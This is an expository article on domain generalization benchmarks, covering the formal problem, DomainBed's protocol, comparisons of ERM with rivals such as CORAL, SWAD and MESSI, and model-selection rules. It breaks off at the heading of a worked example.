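# Domain generalization benchmarks: multi-source and single-source tests of out-of-distribution robustness

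## What domain generalization is and what a test of it must specify

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from one or more sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. The sources may be hospitals, cameras, countries or styles of drawing. Most machine learning experiments don't test this, because the researcher shuffles a dataset and splits it into a training part and a test part, so both parts come from the same sources. People who later use the model can rarely count on their data coming from those sources. A domain generalization benchmark is a collection of datasets, with rules for using them, that measures how well a model performs on data from other sources.

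PACS is a common test case. It has 9,991 images of seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. *Frequency Decomposition to Tap the Potential of Single Domain for Generalization* (2023) reports that an ordinary image classifier trained only on the photographs correctly classified 54.43% of the paintings, 42.74% of the cartoons and 42.02% of the sketches. Random guessing would get about 14%, so some of what the classifier learned from the photographs carried over. But it got more than half of the sketches wrong, whereas a person who knows a giraffe from a photograph would recognise most sketches of one.

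### The formal problem

A *domain* is a set of examples drawn from one distribution. Many papers use the term *environment* for the same thing. The distribution is over inputs and labels jointly, so two domains may differ in what the images look like, in how the images relate to the labels, or in both. *Source domains* are available for training, and the *target domain* is the unseen one used for testing. *In-distribution* (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the training distribution, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from some other distribution. For the classifier above, accuracy on held-out photographs would be ID accuracy, and the 42.02% on sketches is OOD accuracy.

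Suppose there are $M$ training sets, and the examples $(x, y)$ in the $i$-th set come from a distribution $P_i$. A predictor $f$ maps an input to a label, and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong it is on one example. The expected loss on a distribution $P$, also known as the *risk*, is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

*Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines the goal as a predictor with the lowest possible risk on a test distribution $P_{te}$ that differs from every training distribution $P_i$ and is inaccessible during training. If there are $M > 1$ training domains, the setting is *multi-source*, and each example usually carries a label for its domain as well as its class. If $M = 1$, the setting is *single-source*.

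The obvious thing to do is to ignore the domains, pool all the training data and minimize the average error on the pool:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell(f(x_{ij}), y_{ij}), \qquad n = n_1 + \dots + n_M.$$

This is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). It is simply ordinary training, and it is the baseline that any specialised method has to beat.

### Where the problem came from

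In computer vision, concern about poor generalization across domains began with bias in datasets. Torralba and Efros, in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), trained a classifier to identify which of twelve image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance, although all twelve were meant to represent the same visual world. They then trained object classifiers on one collection and tested them on others. For cars, the average score fell from 53.4 when the classifier was tested on the same collection to 27.5 when it was tested on the others. A person classifier trained on Caltech101 scored 99.6 on that collection and 11.8 on LabelMe.

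These scores are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images that contain the object above those that do not. *Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), wrongly reports the 11.8 as an accuracy. With 50 positive images among 1,050, a random ranking would score around 5. In the same table, person classifiers trained on PASCAL or ImageNet scored higher on average on the other collections than on their own (27.1 against 20.7 for PASCAL, and 33.9 against 20.7 for ImageNet). Some test sets are easier than others, so a gap between ID and OOD accuracy reflects both the shift and the difficulty of the target, and a small gap alone is weak evidence of robustness.

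The formal problem came from medicine in the same year. Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), wanted to automate the sorting of blood cells, which experts did by hand for each patient. Each patient is a domain. Their model treats each patient's distribution as a random draw from a common source, so data from past patients is informative about the next one. They trained on 10 patients and tested on 25. Their method misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for a method that pooled the ten patients' data and ignored which patient each cell came from.

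*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) named the problem and distinguished it from *domain adaptation*, in which the target is known in advance and unlabelled data from it is available during training. Domain adaptation can fit the model to the target, but the work has to be repeated for every new patient. In domain generalization, the model is finished before the patient arrives. The distinction was less clear in 2011, when the predictor of Blanchard and colleagues took the new patient's whole unlabelled sample as an input at prediction time. Current benchmarks normally give the model one target input at a time and no information about the target beforehand.

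### What several sources let an algorithm see

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows have green pasture in the background and most photographs of camels have sand, so a classifier can do well in training by relying on the background, then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The link between green and "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, meaning one that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and the cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. The strength of the link varies by country, but the shape of a cow does not. An algorithm can detect this difference only if the training data identify which country each picture came from.

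*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) makes the point precise with handwritten digits that have two binary features, shape and colour. It describes two ways the data could have arisen. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| Process and feature | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shape (stable) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A: colour (unstable) | 80% | 90% | 85% |
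| B: shape (unstable) | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B: colour (stable) | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled columns match, and so do the full joint frequencies. Under either process, for example, both features agree with the label 63.75% of the time, and only colour does 21.25% of the time. No algorithm that sees only the pooled data can therefore tell A from B, even though the right feature to rely on is shape under A and colour under B. When the domains are kept separate, the rows show which feature is the right one.

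The experiment used a test domain in which the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. ERM reached 86% accuracy in training under both processes. On the test domain it got 14.5% under A and 80.1% under B, because it relied on colour in both cases and colour was the stable feature only under B. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every source domain, got 66.4% and 84.7% when given the domain labels. A method that tried to infer the domains from the pool got 67.2% and 17.8%, so in effect it had a built-in preference for shape.

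This toy problem suits IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states the condition that the training domains must meet: the spurious correlations must vary across them while the useful relations stay fixed. If cows stood on grass in 85% of the pictures from both countries, the domain labels would not help identify grass as a spurious cue.

In the single-source setting, an algorithm cannot compare domains to see which regularities hold across them, however many photographs it has. Any assumption about which will hold has to come from outside the data, for instance from a researcher's guess that colour and texture will change and outline will not. ERM is in the same position even when it trains on several sources, because it discards the domain labels.

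### Why every method needs an assumption

Domain labels helped the algorithm in the digit example because shape and colour did not always match. Suppose instead that they always match in every source domain, and that digits with shape 0 and colour 0 have label 0 and those with shape 1 and colour 1 have label 1. Here are two possible target domains.

- Target A: shape 1, colour 0, label 1.
- Target B: shape 1, colour 0, label 0.

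Both fit every training example perfectly. A predictor that answers 1 gets everything right on A and everything wrong on B, a predictor that answers 0 does the reverse, and a coin flip gets half of each right on average. Adding more images or more source domains of the same kind does not help. The case feels easy with real pictures only because people already believe that an object's name depends on its shape.

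*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the paper that introduced the DomainBed suite, notes that domain generalization requires assuming that some statistical regularity is the same in the training and test domains. Methods differ in which regularity they assume. IRM assumes that a relation between features and label that is stable across the sources will also hold in the target. Even that may not be enough. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) adds that the source domains together must contain the full range of the features that cause the label. It cites an earlier proof that without such overlap, generalization is impossible even in a simple linear problem.

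A benchmark score depends on both the algorithm and how well its assumption fits the domains chosen for the benchmark, so a method that fails on PACS can still be the right one for hospital data.

### Average and worst-case scores

"Works on unseen domains" is also ambiguous, because there are many of them. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, set out the two usual readings. Write $R_e(f)$ for the risk in domain $e$, $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of all possible domains and $Q$ for a probability distribution over them. The average-case goal and the worst-case goal are

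$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\,[R_e(f)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(f).$$

A predictor that is good on average can be bad on a large minority of domains. The worst-case goal guards against this, but it tends to produce overcautious predictors and, as the example above shows, can't be reached without restricting how domains may differ. As a compromise, Eastwood and colleagues propose minimizing the risk level that the predictor stays under in, say, 90% of domains. Estimating that level precisely takes many more domains than the four in PACS.

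Benchmarks measure the two goals as the mean accuracy over the target domains and the lowest accuracy among them. These two measures can rank methods differently. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) collects published PACS results in which ERM averages 85.5% and CORAL, a method that matches feature statistics across domains, averages 86.2%. On sketches, the hardest domain for both, ERM scores 79.3% and CORAL 78.8%, but the error margins on these sketch figures are about one point, so the difference is too small to tell which method is better in the worst case.

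### The choices a benchmark has to state

An OOD accuracy means little until the reader knows how the experimenter settled six things.

1. *Datasets.* A method can suit one kind of shift and look general. Enomoto (2025), in *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization*, found that adding artificial paintings, cartoons and sketches to the training data helped a good deal on PACS and much less on other datasets.

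2. *Split into sources and targets.* Leave-one-domain-out testing makes each domain in turn the target and trains on all the others. Train-on-one testing makes each domain in turn the only source. Other splits exist: *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) trains on two PACS domains and tests on the other two. ERM averaged 90.7% there with art and sketches as sources, and 72.3% with art and photographs. The names are no safe guide, since *Frequency Decomposition to Tap the Potential of Single Domain for Generalization* uses "leave-one-out" for a train-on-one test.

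3. *Backbone and its pretraining.* The backbone is the network, usually pretrained, that the experimenter fine-tunes on the source domains. Larger ones tend to score higher. Pretraining may also have covered the target already, a possibility that *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises for models trained on very large image collections.

4. *Model selection*, meaning the choice of hyperparameters and training checkpoint, and whether any target data played a part in it. The settings matter a great deal. In the train-on-one results of *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), switching between two standard optimizers, Adam and SGD, moves the PACS score from 64.3% to 49.5%. On VLCS, another four-domain image dataset, SGD is the better of the two, 60.4% to 56.2%.

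5. *Number of repeats*, and what changed between them. New random seeds capture only some of the luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran the hyperparameter search each time as well, since a method may win because its search got lucky.

6. *Averaging.* The headline number may be a mean over targets, over datasets, over runs or over all three, or it may be the worst target. A mean over domains also gives a small domain the same weight as a large one.

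Without these details, even a comparison with the baseline is hard to trust. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* reran ERM and got 84.1% on PACS and 74.5% on VLCS, compared with published figures of 85.5% and 77.5%. These drops of 1.4 and 3.0 points are larger than CORAL's published leads over ERM on the same datasets, 0.7 and 1.3 points. A new method could therefore beat the rerun baseline but not the published one.

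*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) specifies most of the list in one short appendix passage. One domain is the target and the rest are sources. 20% of each source is set aside for validation, and the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy is selected. No target data is used at any stage before testing. The score is the mean over all targets and three random seeds.

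## Running a multi-source test with DomainBed

DomainBed is an open-source code suite for multi-source tests that fixes most of the choices listed above. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built it at Facebook AI Research because earlier papers used different datasets, networks and hyperparameter selection methods, which some papers didn't report. This made it hard to tell whether a higher score came from a better method or better tuning. DomainBed uses the same datasets and training code for every method. One command runs the whole experiment and produces the results tables. Many later papers use its protocol or a shortened version of it.

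### The seven datasets

All seven datasets are for image classification.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) | 2 | 70,000 | How a digit's colour relates to its label |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 (0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75°) | 10 | 70,000 | Angle of the digit |
| PACS | 4 (art, cartoon, photo, sketch) | 7 | 9,991 | Style of picture |
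| VLCS | 4 (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 5 | 10,729 | Collection the photograph came from |
| Office-Home | 4 (art, clipart, product, real) | 65 | 15,588 | Style of picture |
| Terra Incognita | 4 (L100, L38, L43, L46) | 10 | 24,788 | Location of the camera that photographed the animal |
| DomainNet | 6 (clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch) | 345 | 586,575 | Style of picture |

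The first two are synthetic variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so the experimenter knows exactly what changes between domains and could cheat by reproducing that change in the training data. For example, adding rotated copies of the digits would solve Rotated MNIST. DomainBed therefore allows no augmentation on these two datasets. The usual version of Rotated MNIST also reuses the same 1,000 digits at every angle, which leaks test data because the same digit appears in both a source and the target. DomainBed divides the digits among the domains instead.

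DomainNet has almost sixty times as many images as PACS, but each dataset counts equally in the overall average.

### The procedure

Take PACS with sketches as the target.

1. *Hold out the target.* The algorithm trains on art, cartoons and photographs. Each of the other domains takes its turn as the target later.

2. *Split every domain 80/20 at random.* The algorithm trains on the larger parts of the three sources, and model selection uses the smaller parts. The final score comes from the larger part of the target, so from 80% of the sketches. The other 20% of the sketches are there only for oracle selection.

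3. *Load the backbone.* This is ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. DomainBed replaces its last layer with a new one for the seven PACS classes, puts a dropout layer before it and fine-tunes the network. The batch normalization layers stay frozen. These layers rescale features using statistics of the current batch, and such statistics differ between domains. The two digit datasets use a small convolutional network instead.

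4. *Augment the training images.* DomainBed crops each image at random, resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels, flips it horizontally half the time, jitters its colours and turns it grey with 10% probability.

5. *Train.* At each step the algorithm receives one batch from every source, and all the batches are the same size. ERM in DomainBed therefore gives the sources equal weight however many images they have, which differs slightly from the pooled average defined earlier.

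6. *Search for hyperparameters.* DomainBed draws 20 settings at random and trains a network with each. For ResNet-50 the learning rate lies between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3.5}$, the batch size between 8 and 45 images per source, and the weight decay between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$. Some methods have settings of their own, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, which can be anything from 0.1 to 100,000. The search starts afresh for each algorithm and each target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that more than 20 draws did not improve the results significantly.

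7. *Select one of the 20 networks.* Under training-domain selection, the winner is the one with the highest accuracy on the smaller parts of the sources. The suite also offers two other rules, which the next section compares.

8. *Repeat the whole study three times*, with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits.

For each repetition, DomainBed averages the selected networks' accuracies over the four targets. The published score is the mean of these three averages, and the figure after the ± sign is its standard error.

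### What it costs

The datasets have 3 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 31 possible targets. The first version of the study compared nine algorithms, so training-domain selection alone needs

$$31 \text{ targets} \times 9 \text{ algorithms} \times 20 \text{ settings} \times 3 \text{ repeats} = 16{,}740 \text{ networks}.$$

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks. This total includes extra networks for leave-one-domain-out selection, which are trained on fewer domains because the method holds out one of the sources as well as the target.

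Testing one new algorithm with only training-domain selection requires training 1,860 networks, of which 1,320 are ResNet-50s on the five datasets with larger images. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports that ERM with this backbone takes 104 seconds per 1,000 training steps on PACS, using an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed and 5,000 steps per network, training the 1,320 networks would take about eight days on one H100. A method that takes twelve times as long per step would need more than three months.

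Researchers therefore take shortcuts. *SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet et al., 2021) omitted leave-one-domain-out selection because of the compute it requires, and *SWAD* (Cha, Chun et al., 2021) searched a smaller range of hyperparameters. A comparison remains fair if researchers apply the same shortcut to the baseline.

### ERM and its rivals

The first version of the DomainBed paper appeared in July 2020. A later version, published at ICLR 2021, added five algorithms and reran all the experiments. The table gives each method's average accuracy over the seven datasets under training-domain selection.

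| Method | What it does | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Minimizes average error | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| IRM | Learns features for which the same linear classifier is best in every source | 66.0 | 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to sources with larger errors | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images from different sources, with their labels blended too | 67.1 | 66.7 |
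| MLDG | Rehearses the shift in training: updates on some sources, then checks the result on the others | 66.8 | 66.7 |
| DANN | Trains features so that a second network can't tell which source they came from | 66.4 | 66.1 |
| C-DANN | Does the same separately for each class | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of the features across sources | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| MMD | Matches whole feature distributions, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8 | 63.3 |
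| VREx | Penalizes differences in error between sources | – | 65.6 |
| MTL | Gives the classifier a summary of the domain as a second input | – | 66.2 |
| ARM | Computes such a summary with a separate network | – | 66.1 |
| SagNet | Keeps an image's content and randomizes its style | – | 67.2 |
| RSC | Repeatedly discards the features that respond most strongly | – | 66.1 |

In the first version, ERM averaged 67.0%, CORAL did best with 67.2%, and IRM got 66.0%. No method beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three selection rules. This was a surprise at the time, because the paper introducing each method had shown it beating ERM.

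Differences were larger on individual datasets than in the average. Mixup beat ERM by 1.5 points on Office-Home and 1.7 on Terra Incognita, but trailed it by 1.6 points on DomainNet. GroupDRO was within two points of ERM on six datasets but 7.5 points behind on DomainNet. Someone with a particular problem should look at the results on the most similar dataset before the average.

The average also depends on which datasets it includes. In the first version, all nine methods scored within half a point of ERM on both digit datasets, so including those datasets brings every method's average closer to ERM's. In the later version, CORAL leads ERM by 0.9 points over seven datasets and by 1.2 points (64.5 against 63.3) without the digit datasets.

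### Why ERM did so well

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected four causes for ERM's strong results: a bigger network than most earlier papers had used, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, the use of all the digits. On PACS, for instance, their ERM got 85.7%, while the best earlier result they listed was 84.5%. This shows how weak the earlier baselines were, but they wrote that their result "does not refute prior work", since some rival methods might pull ahead of ERM if they received the same improvements.

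The later version tested two of the four causes, the larger network and augmentation, by running ERM on the five non-digit datasets with and without each. Recomputed from the individual scores, using ResNet-50 instead of the smaller ResNet-18 raised the average by 5.3 points, and augmentation raised it by 0.8. The printed averages, which don't match those scores, are 66.6% for ResNet-50 with augmentation, 66.0% for ResNet-50 without it, and 62.8% for ResNet-18. The five ResNet-50 scores with augmentation average 63.3%, and 66.6% is the average over all seven datasets. The effect of augmentation varied a lot by dataset. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points on Terra Incognita and lowered it by 1.2 on Office-Home.

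So most of ERM's advantage over the older literature probably came from the backbone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that, among backbones pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet accuracy is the main influence on the OOD score. They also explain why so many rivals score about the same as ERM. Several have a penalty whose weight can go to zero or close to it, which reduces the method to ERM.

### What the later version changed

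The five new algorithms brought the total to 58,000 trained models. The later version also narrowed a claim about ERM. In the first version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz claimed that ERM outperformed all previously published results. By 2021 this was no longer true on PACS, where the paper that introduced RSC had reported 87.8%, compared with 85.5% for the new run of ERM. The revised claim was that ERM did better on average, with 81.9% over four datasets compared with 81.6% for a composite of the best published result on each. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under the DomainBed protocol, it got 85.2% on PACS, slightly below ERM.

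The later version repeats the claim that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. The claim holds under training-domain selection, but not under leave-one-domain-out selection, where CORAL averages 65.0%, 1.8 points above ERM's 63.2%. The paper also reports that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and it recommends that practitioners use either ERM or CORAL.

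About two thirds of MMD's fall from 66.8% to 63.3% comes from DomainNet, where its score dropped from 39.4 ± 0.8 to 23.4 ± 9.5. Most of the rest comes from Terra Incognita, where it dropped from 49.3% to 42.2%. The error margin of 9.5 points means the three repetitions on DomainNet gave very different results, so the average is a poor measure of how well MMD works when training goes normally.

### How large a lead has to be

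The error margins give a rough test. If methods A and B have standard errors $s_A$ and $s_B$, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$s_{A-B} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}.$$

With three repetitions each, a standard t-test at the 5% level requires the difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. On PACS in the later version, CORAL scores 86.2 ± 0.3 and ERM 85.5 ± 0.2. The standard error of the difference is 0.36, so CORAL's lead of 0.7 points falls short of the required 1.0 or so. On Terra Incognita the two standard errors are 1.0 and 1.8, so the lead would have to be 5.7 points, which very few papers claim on any dataset.

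This test is still lenient toward new methods. In a table with thirteen rivals, there are thirteen opportunities for a method to win by chance. Three numbers are also too few to estimate a standard error well. For example, *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 81.5 ± 0.0 for ERM on PACS, which can hardly mean that a fourth run would give exactly 81.5.

### One baseline, several scores

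The 81.5 is one of many scores for ERM on PACS, the most familiar baseline in the field. These scores appear to measure the same quantity, but they vary depending on who ran the test.

| ERM on PACS | Reported by | Backbone | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7 ± 0.5 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, first version | ResNet-50 | Full protocol |
| 85.5 ± 0.2 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later version | ResNet-50 | Full protocol, run again |
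| 85.3 ± 0.4 | Cha and colleagues, side experiment | ResNet-50 | 60% of each source for training instead of 80% |
| 84.2 | Cha and colleagues, main experiment | ResNet-50 | Smaller hyperparameter search |
| 83.8 ± 0.8 | *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | ResNet-50 | 80/20 split, training-domain selection, three seeds |
| 81.5 ± 0.0 | Ye and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 90/10 split, no dropout, batch normalization not frozen, different augmentation |
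| 79.1 ± 0.8 | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later version | ResNet-18 | DomainBed's usual settings |

The two DomainBed averages, 85.7% and 85.5%, agree more closely than the results for individual domains. Between the versions, accuracy fell from 88.1% to 84.7% on art paintings and rose from 78.0% to 80.8% on cartoons, and these changes nearly cancelled in the average. A claim about one target domain therefore needs a much larger margin than a claim about the average.

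The 83.8 result uses the same backbone, split and selection rule as the 85.5 result, so these settings don't explain the 1.7-point drop. Chance may explain part of it, given a margin of 0.8, and so may tuning details.

Ye and colleagues got 81.5% with ResNet-18, a smaller backbone that they chose because earlier work used it and because they expected a smaller model to show larger differences between algorithms. Under DomainBed's settings, switching to ResNet-18 lowers the score by 6.4 points, to 79.1%. The four other changes that Ye and colleagues made seem to recover 2.4 of those points, but we can't tell from the two scores alone which changes helped.

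The spread is 1.9 points among the ResNet-50 rows and 6.6 points over the whole table. CORAL's lead of 0.7 points is well below both. Researchers could unintentionally produce a lead of that size by running their own method a little more carefully than the baseline.

The ranking of methods can flip too. On PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, the later DomainBed results, from 2021, put CORAL 1.2 points ahead of ERM (61.0 against 59.8). *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, from 2026, puts CORAL 1.7 points behind ERM on the same four datasets with the same backbone (58.1 against 59.8). Its table also includes Fishr, which makes gradients agree across sources, at 60.8, and LFME, which trains one network with the help of several domain experts, at 60.4. Both score higher than CORAL in that table but lower than CORAL's 61.0 in the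 2021 results.

When reading a results table, then, it helps to check a few things before looking at the row in bold:

- *Which datasets are in the average.* ERM's later DomainBed results average 66.6 over all seven datasets, 63.3 without the digits and 59.8 if VLCS goes as well. All three numbers appear in the literature as "the average".
- *Whether the baseline is a copy or a rerun.* The baseline rows of Shahtalebi and colleagues match DomainBed's down to the error margins, so they evidently reused the published numbers. Since they ran their own method in the same suite, this is reasonable. Their method averaged 64.6%, two points below ERM.
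- *Whether ERM has the same backbone as the new method.* If it doesn't, the table can't separate the method from the network. Their pretraining data should match too.

### Methods that do beat ERM

Some later methods have leads that survive these checks. The clearest early case is SWAD, short for stochastic weight averaging densely. Cha and colleagues start from the observation that ERM's accuracy on PACS peaks within a few passes through the data and then fluctuates, so that the result depends heavily on which checkpoint the experimenter happens to keep. SWAD avoids the choice by averaging the weights of many checkpoints:

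1. Train as usual and watch the loss on the held-out parts of the sources.
2. When that loss first stops falling, start collecting the network's weights after every training step.
3. Stop when the loss has stayed about 30% above its level at the start of collection (20% on VLCS).
4. Average all the collected weights into one network, which is the same size as the original.

The theory behind SWAD concerns *flat minima*, regions where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Cha and colleagues prove a bound on target error that is smaller for flat solutions, and they confirm on PACS that SWAD's solutions are flatter than ERM's. The bound also contains a term for the distance between source and target, which averaging weights does not reduce.

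With ResNet-50, SWAD averages 66.9% on the five non-digit datasets, 3.6 points above DomainBed's 63.3% for ERM. But Cha and colleagues increased the training steps on DomainNet from 5,000 to 15,000, which alone raised ERM there from 40.9% to 44.0%. Their own rerun of ERM averages 64.2% and is the fairer baseline, so SWAD's lead is 2.7 points. SWAD leads on all five datasets, and its 88.1 ± 0.1 on PACS is higher than every ResNet-50 figure for ERM in the table above. Combining SWAD with CORAL raises the average to 67.3%.

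Flatness may not be the whole explanation. SAM, another method for finding flat minima, scored 43.3% on Terra Incognita, below ERM's published 46.1%, and adding SAM to SWAD lowered SWAD's average from 66.9% to 65.5%. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM makes the collected weights too similar for averaging to help much.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had taken ERM's strong results in DomainBed to suggest that standard techniques for improving ID accuracy are also very effective at improving OOD accuracy. In a side experiment on PACS, Cha and colleagues tested eight such techniques, including SWAD. All eight significantly raised ID accuracy, but only the two based on stochastic weight averaging also significantly raised OOD accuracy. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, raised ID accuracy from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered OOD accuracy from 85.3% to 83.8%.

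The best recent scores under the protocol come from *mixtures of experts*. These networks contain several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to the answer for a given image. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* proposes MESSI, which has six experts. Its premise is that some useful features are stable across only some of the sources, so a method like CORAL, which makes features match across all of them, discards information. MESSI matches a class's features between two sources only to the extent that the same expert handles that class in both.

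MESSI runs on DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer, so its scores aren't comparable with those of ERM on ResNet-50. The paper also reports ERM results on DeiT-S/16. The averages below cover PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet.

| Method | Backbone | Average | ERM on the same backbone | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGM (also seeks flat minima) | ResNet-50 | 61.9 | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| GMoE (an earlier mixture of experts) | DeiT-S/16 | 64.2 | 61.9 | 2.3 |
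| MESSI | DeiT-S/16 | 66.2 | 61.9 | 4.3 |

MESSI scores 6.4 points above ERM with ResNet-50, but 2.1 of those points come from the change of backbone. The transformer isn't better on Terra Incognita, where ERM drops from 47.2% with ResNet-50 to 42.0% with DeiT-S/16. MESSI's 49.3% there is about level with the 49.5% of LFME, the best ResNet-50 method in the paper.

Even with a fixed backbone, a gain could come from the new training objective or from the added experts. MESSI's paper tests this on PACS. ERM on the plain transformer scores 86.2%. Adding the experts and the router without matching features raises the score to 89.1 ± 0.3%, and the full method reaches 90.9 ± 0.7%. The architecture therefore accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 points and the training objective for 1.8. The paper attributes the gain to the objective "rather than additional MoE capacity", which is hard to reconcile with that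 split. If the margins are standard errors, as in DomainBed, the 1.8 points are also less than the 2.1 that the t-test above requires. The control experiments do support the premise about matching features, since forcing features to match across all sources lowered the score to 87.1%, compared with 89.1% without matching.

Training the best version of MESSI takes 12.4 times as long per step as ERM on ResNet-50, mostly because of the calculation that compares feature distributions. SWAD adds little to normal training time, since it only keeps a running average of the weights. MESSI's main results table leaves SWAD out, but on the same four datasets SWAD's published scores average 63.8%, nearly two points above SAGM and within half a point of GMoE. These scores come from different papers, whose setups may differ, and SWAD trained longer on DomainNet. Even so, a 2021 method on an older backbone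 comes close to much of the improvement later papers report, and any new method should have to beat it as well as ERM.

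## Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

In ordinary machine learning, a researcher can choose between two learning rates by training a network with each and keeping the one that does better on held-out data. This works because the held-out data and the test data share a distribution. In domain generalization, data from the target domain can't be used until the final test, so no validation set has the target's distribution. A DomainBed search produces 20 networks, and the one that does best on held-out photographs and cartoons may not be the best on sketches.

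Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing a model is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the network's weights, because it also requires an assumption about how the target domain relates to the sources. They say researchers had wrongly treated it as a detail of experimental design. If a paper doesn't report its selection method, readers can't rule out that the test data guided the choice.

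### Three selection rules

Let $h$ be one setting of the hyperparameters, $f_h$ the network trained with it on all $M$ sources, and $A_D(f)$ the accuracy of a network $f$ on data $D$.

**Training-domain validation.** This is the rule behind most of the DomainBed scores in the previous section. If $V$ is the pooled held-out data from the sources, the rule is

$$h^* = \arg\max_h A_V(f_h).$$

Choosing a model by its performance on the source domains assumes that the target resembles them closely enough for the ranking of models to carry over. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a 2010 theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that bounds the target error by the source error plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is large, the bound gives little reason to trust the ranking.

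**Leave-one-domain-out selection.** Suppose the target is sketches and the sources are art, cartoons and photographs. For each setting, the experimenter trains three networks: one on art and cartoons, one on art and photographs, and one on cartoons and photographs. Each network is then scored on the source missing from its training data. The setting with the best average wins, and the experimenter uses it to train a final network on all three sources. If $f_h^{-i}$ is the network trained without source $i$, the rule is

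$$h^* = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i\big(f_h^{-i}\big).$$

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation assumes that the source and target domains are all random draws from one distribution over domains, so performance on a held-out source predicts performance on the target. It needs at least two sources. It also takes a lot of compute, since three sources and 20 hyperparameter settings require training 60 networks before the final one. In that case, the settings are tuned for training on two sources, while the final network is trained on all three.

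Leave-one-domain-out selection is easy to confuse with leave-one-domain-out testing. In testing, the held-out domain is the target, and accuracy on it is the published score, whereas in selection it is one of the sources, and the experimenter uses accuracy on it only to choose a setting. A paper can use leave-one-domain-out testing with any of the three selection rules, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone how the method was tuned.

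**Oracle selection.** The experimenter keeps the network with the highest accuracy on labelled validation data from the target domain. Domain generalization is supposed to work without access to such data, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark. They include it to see what a method could achieve if the selection problem were solved. They allow only 20 queries per algorithm, one for each setting in the search, to keep selection from becoming training on the target. All networks train for the same number of steps, and they evaluate only the final checkpoint because checking every one would add many more queries.

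An oracle score can be too high because model selection uses the target domain, or too low because the limit on queries restricts the search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to each accuracy before the experimenter sees it as another possible safeguard, an idea borrowed from differential privacy.

### A worked example with coloured digits

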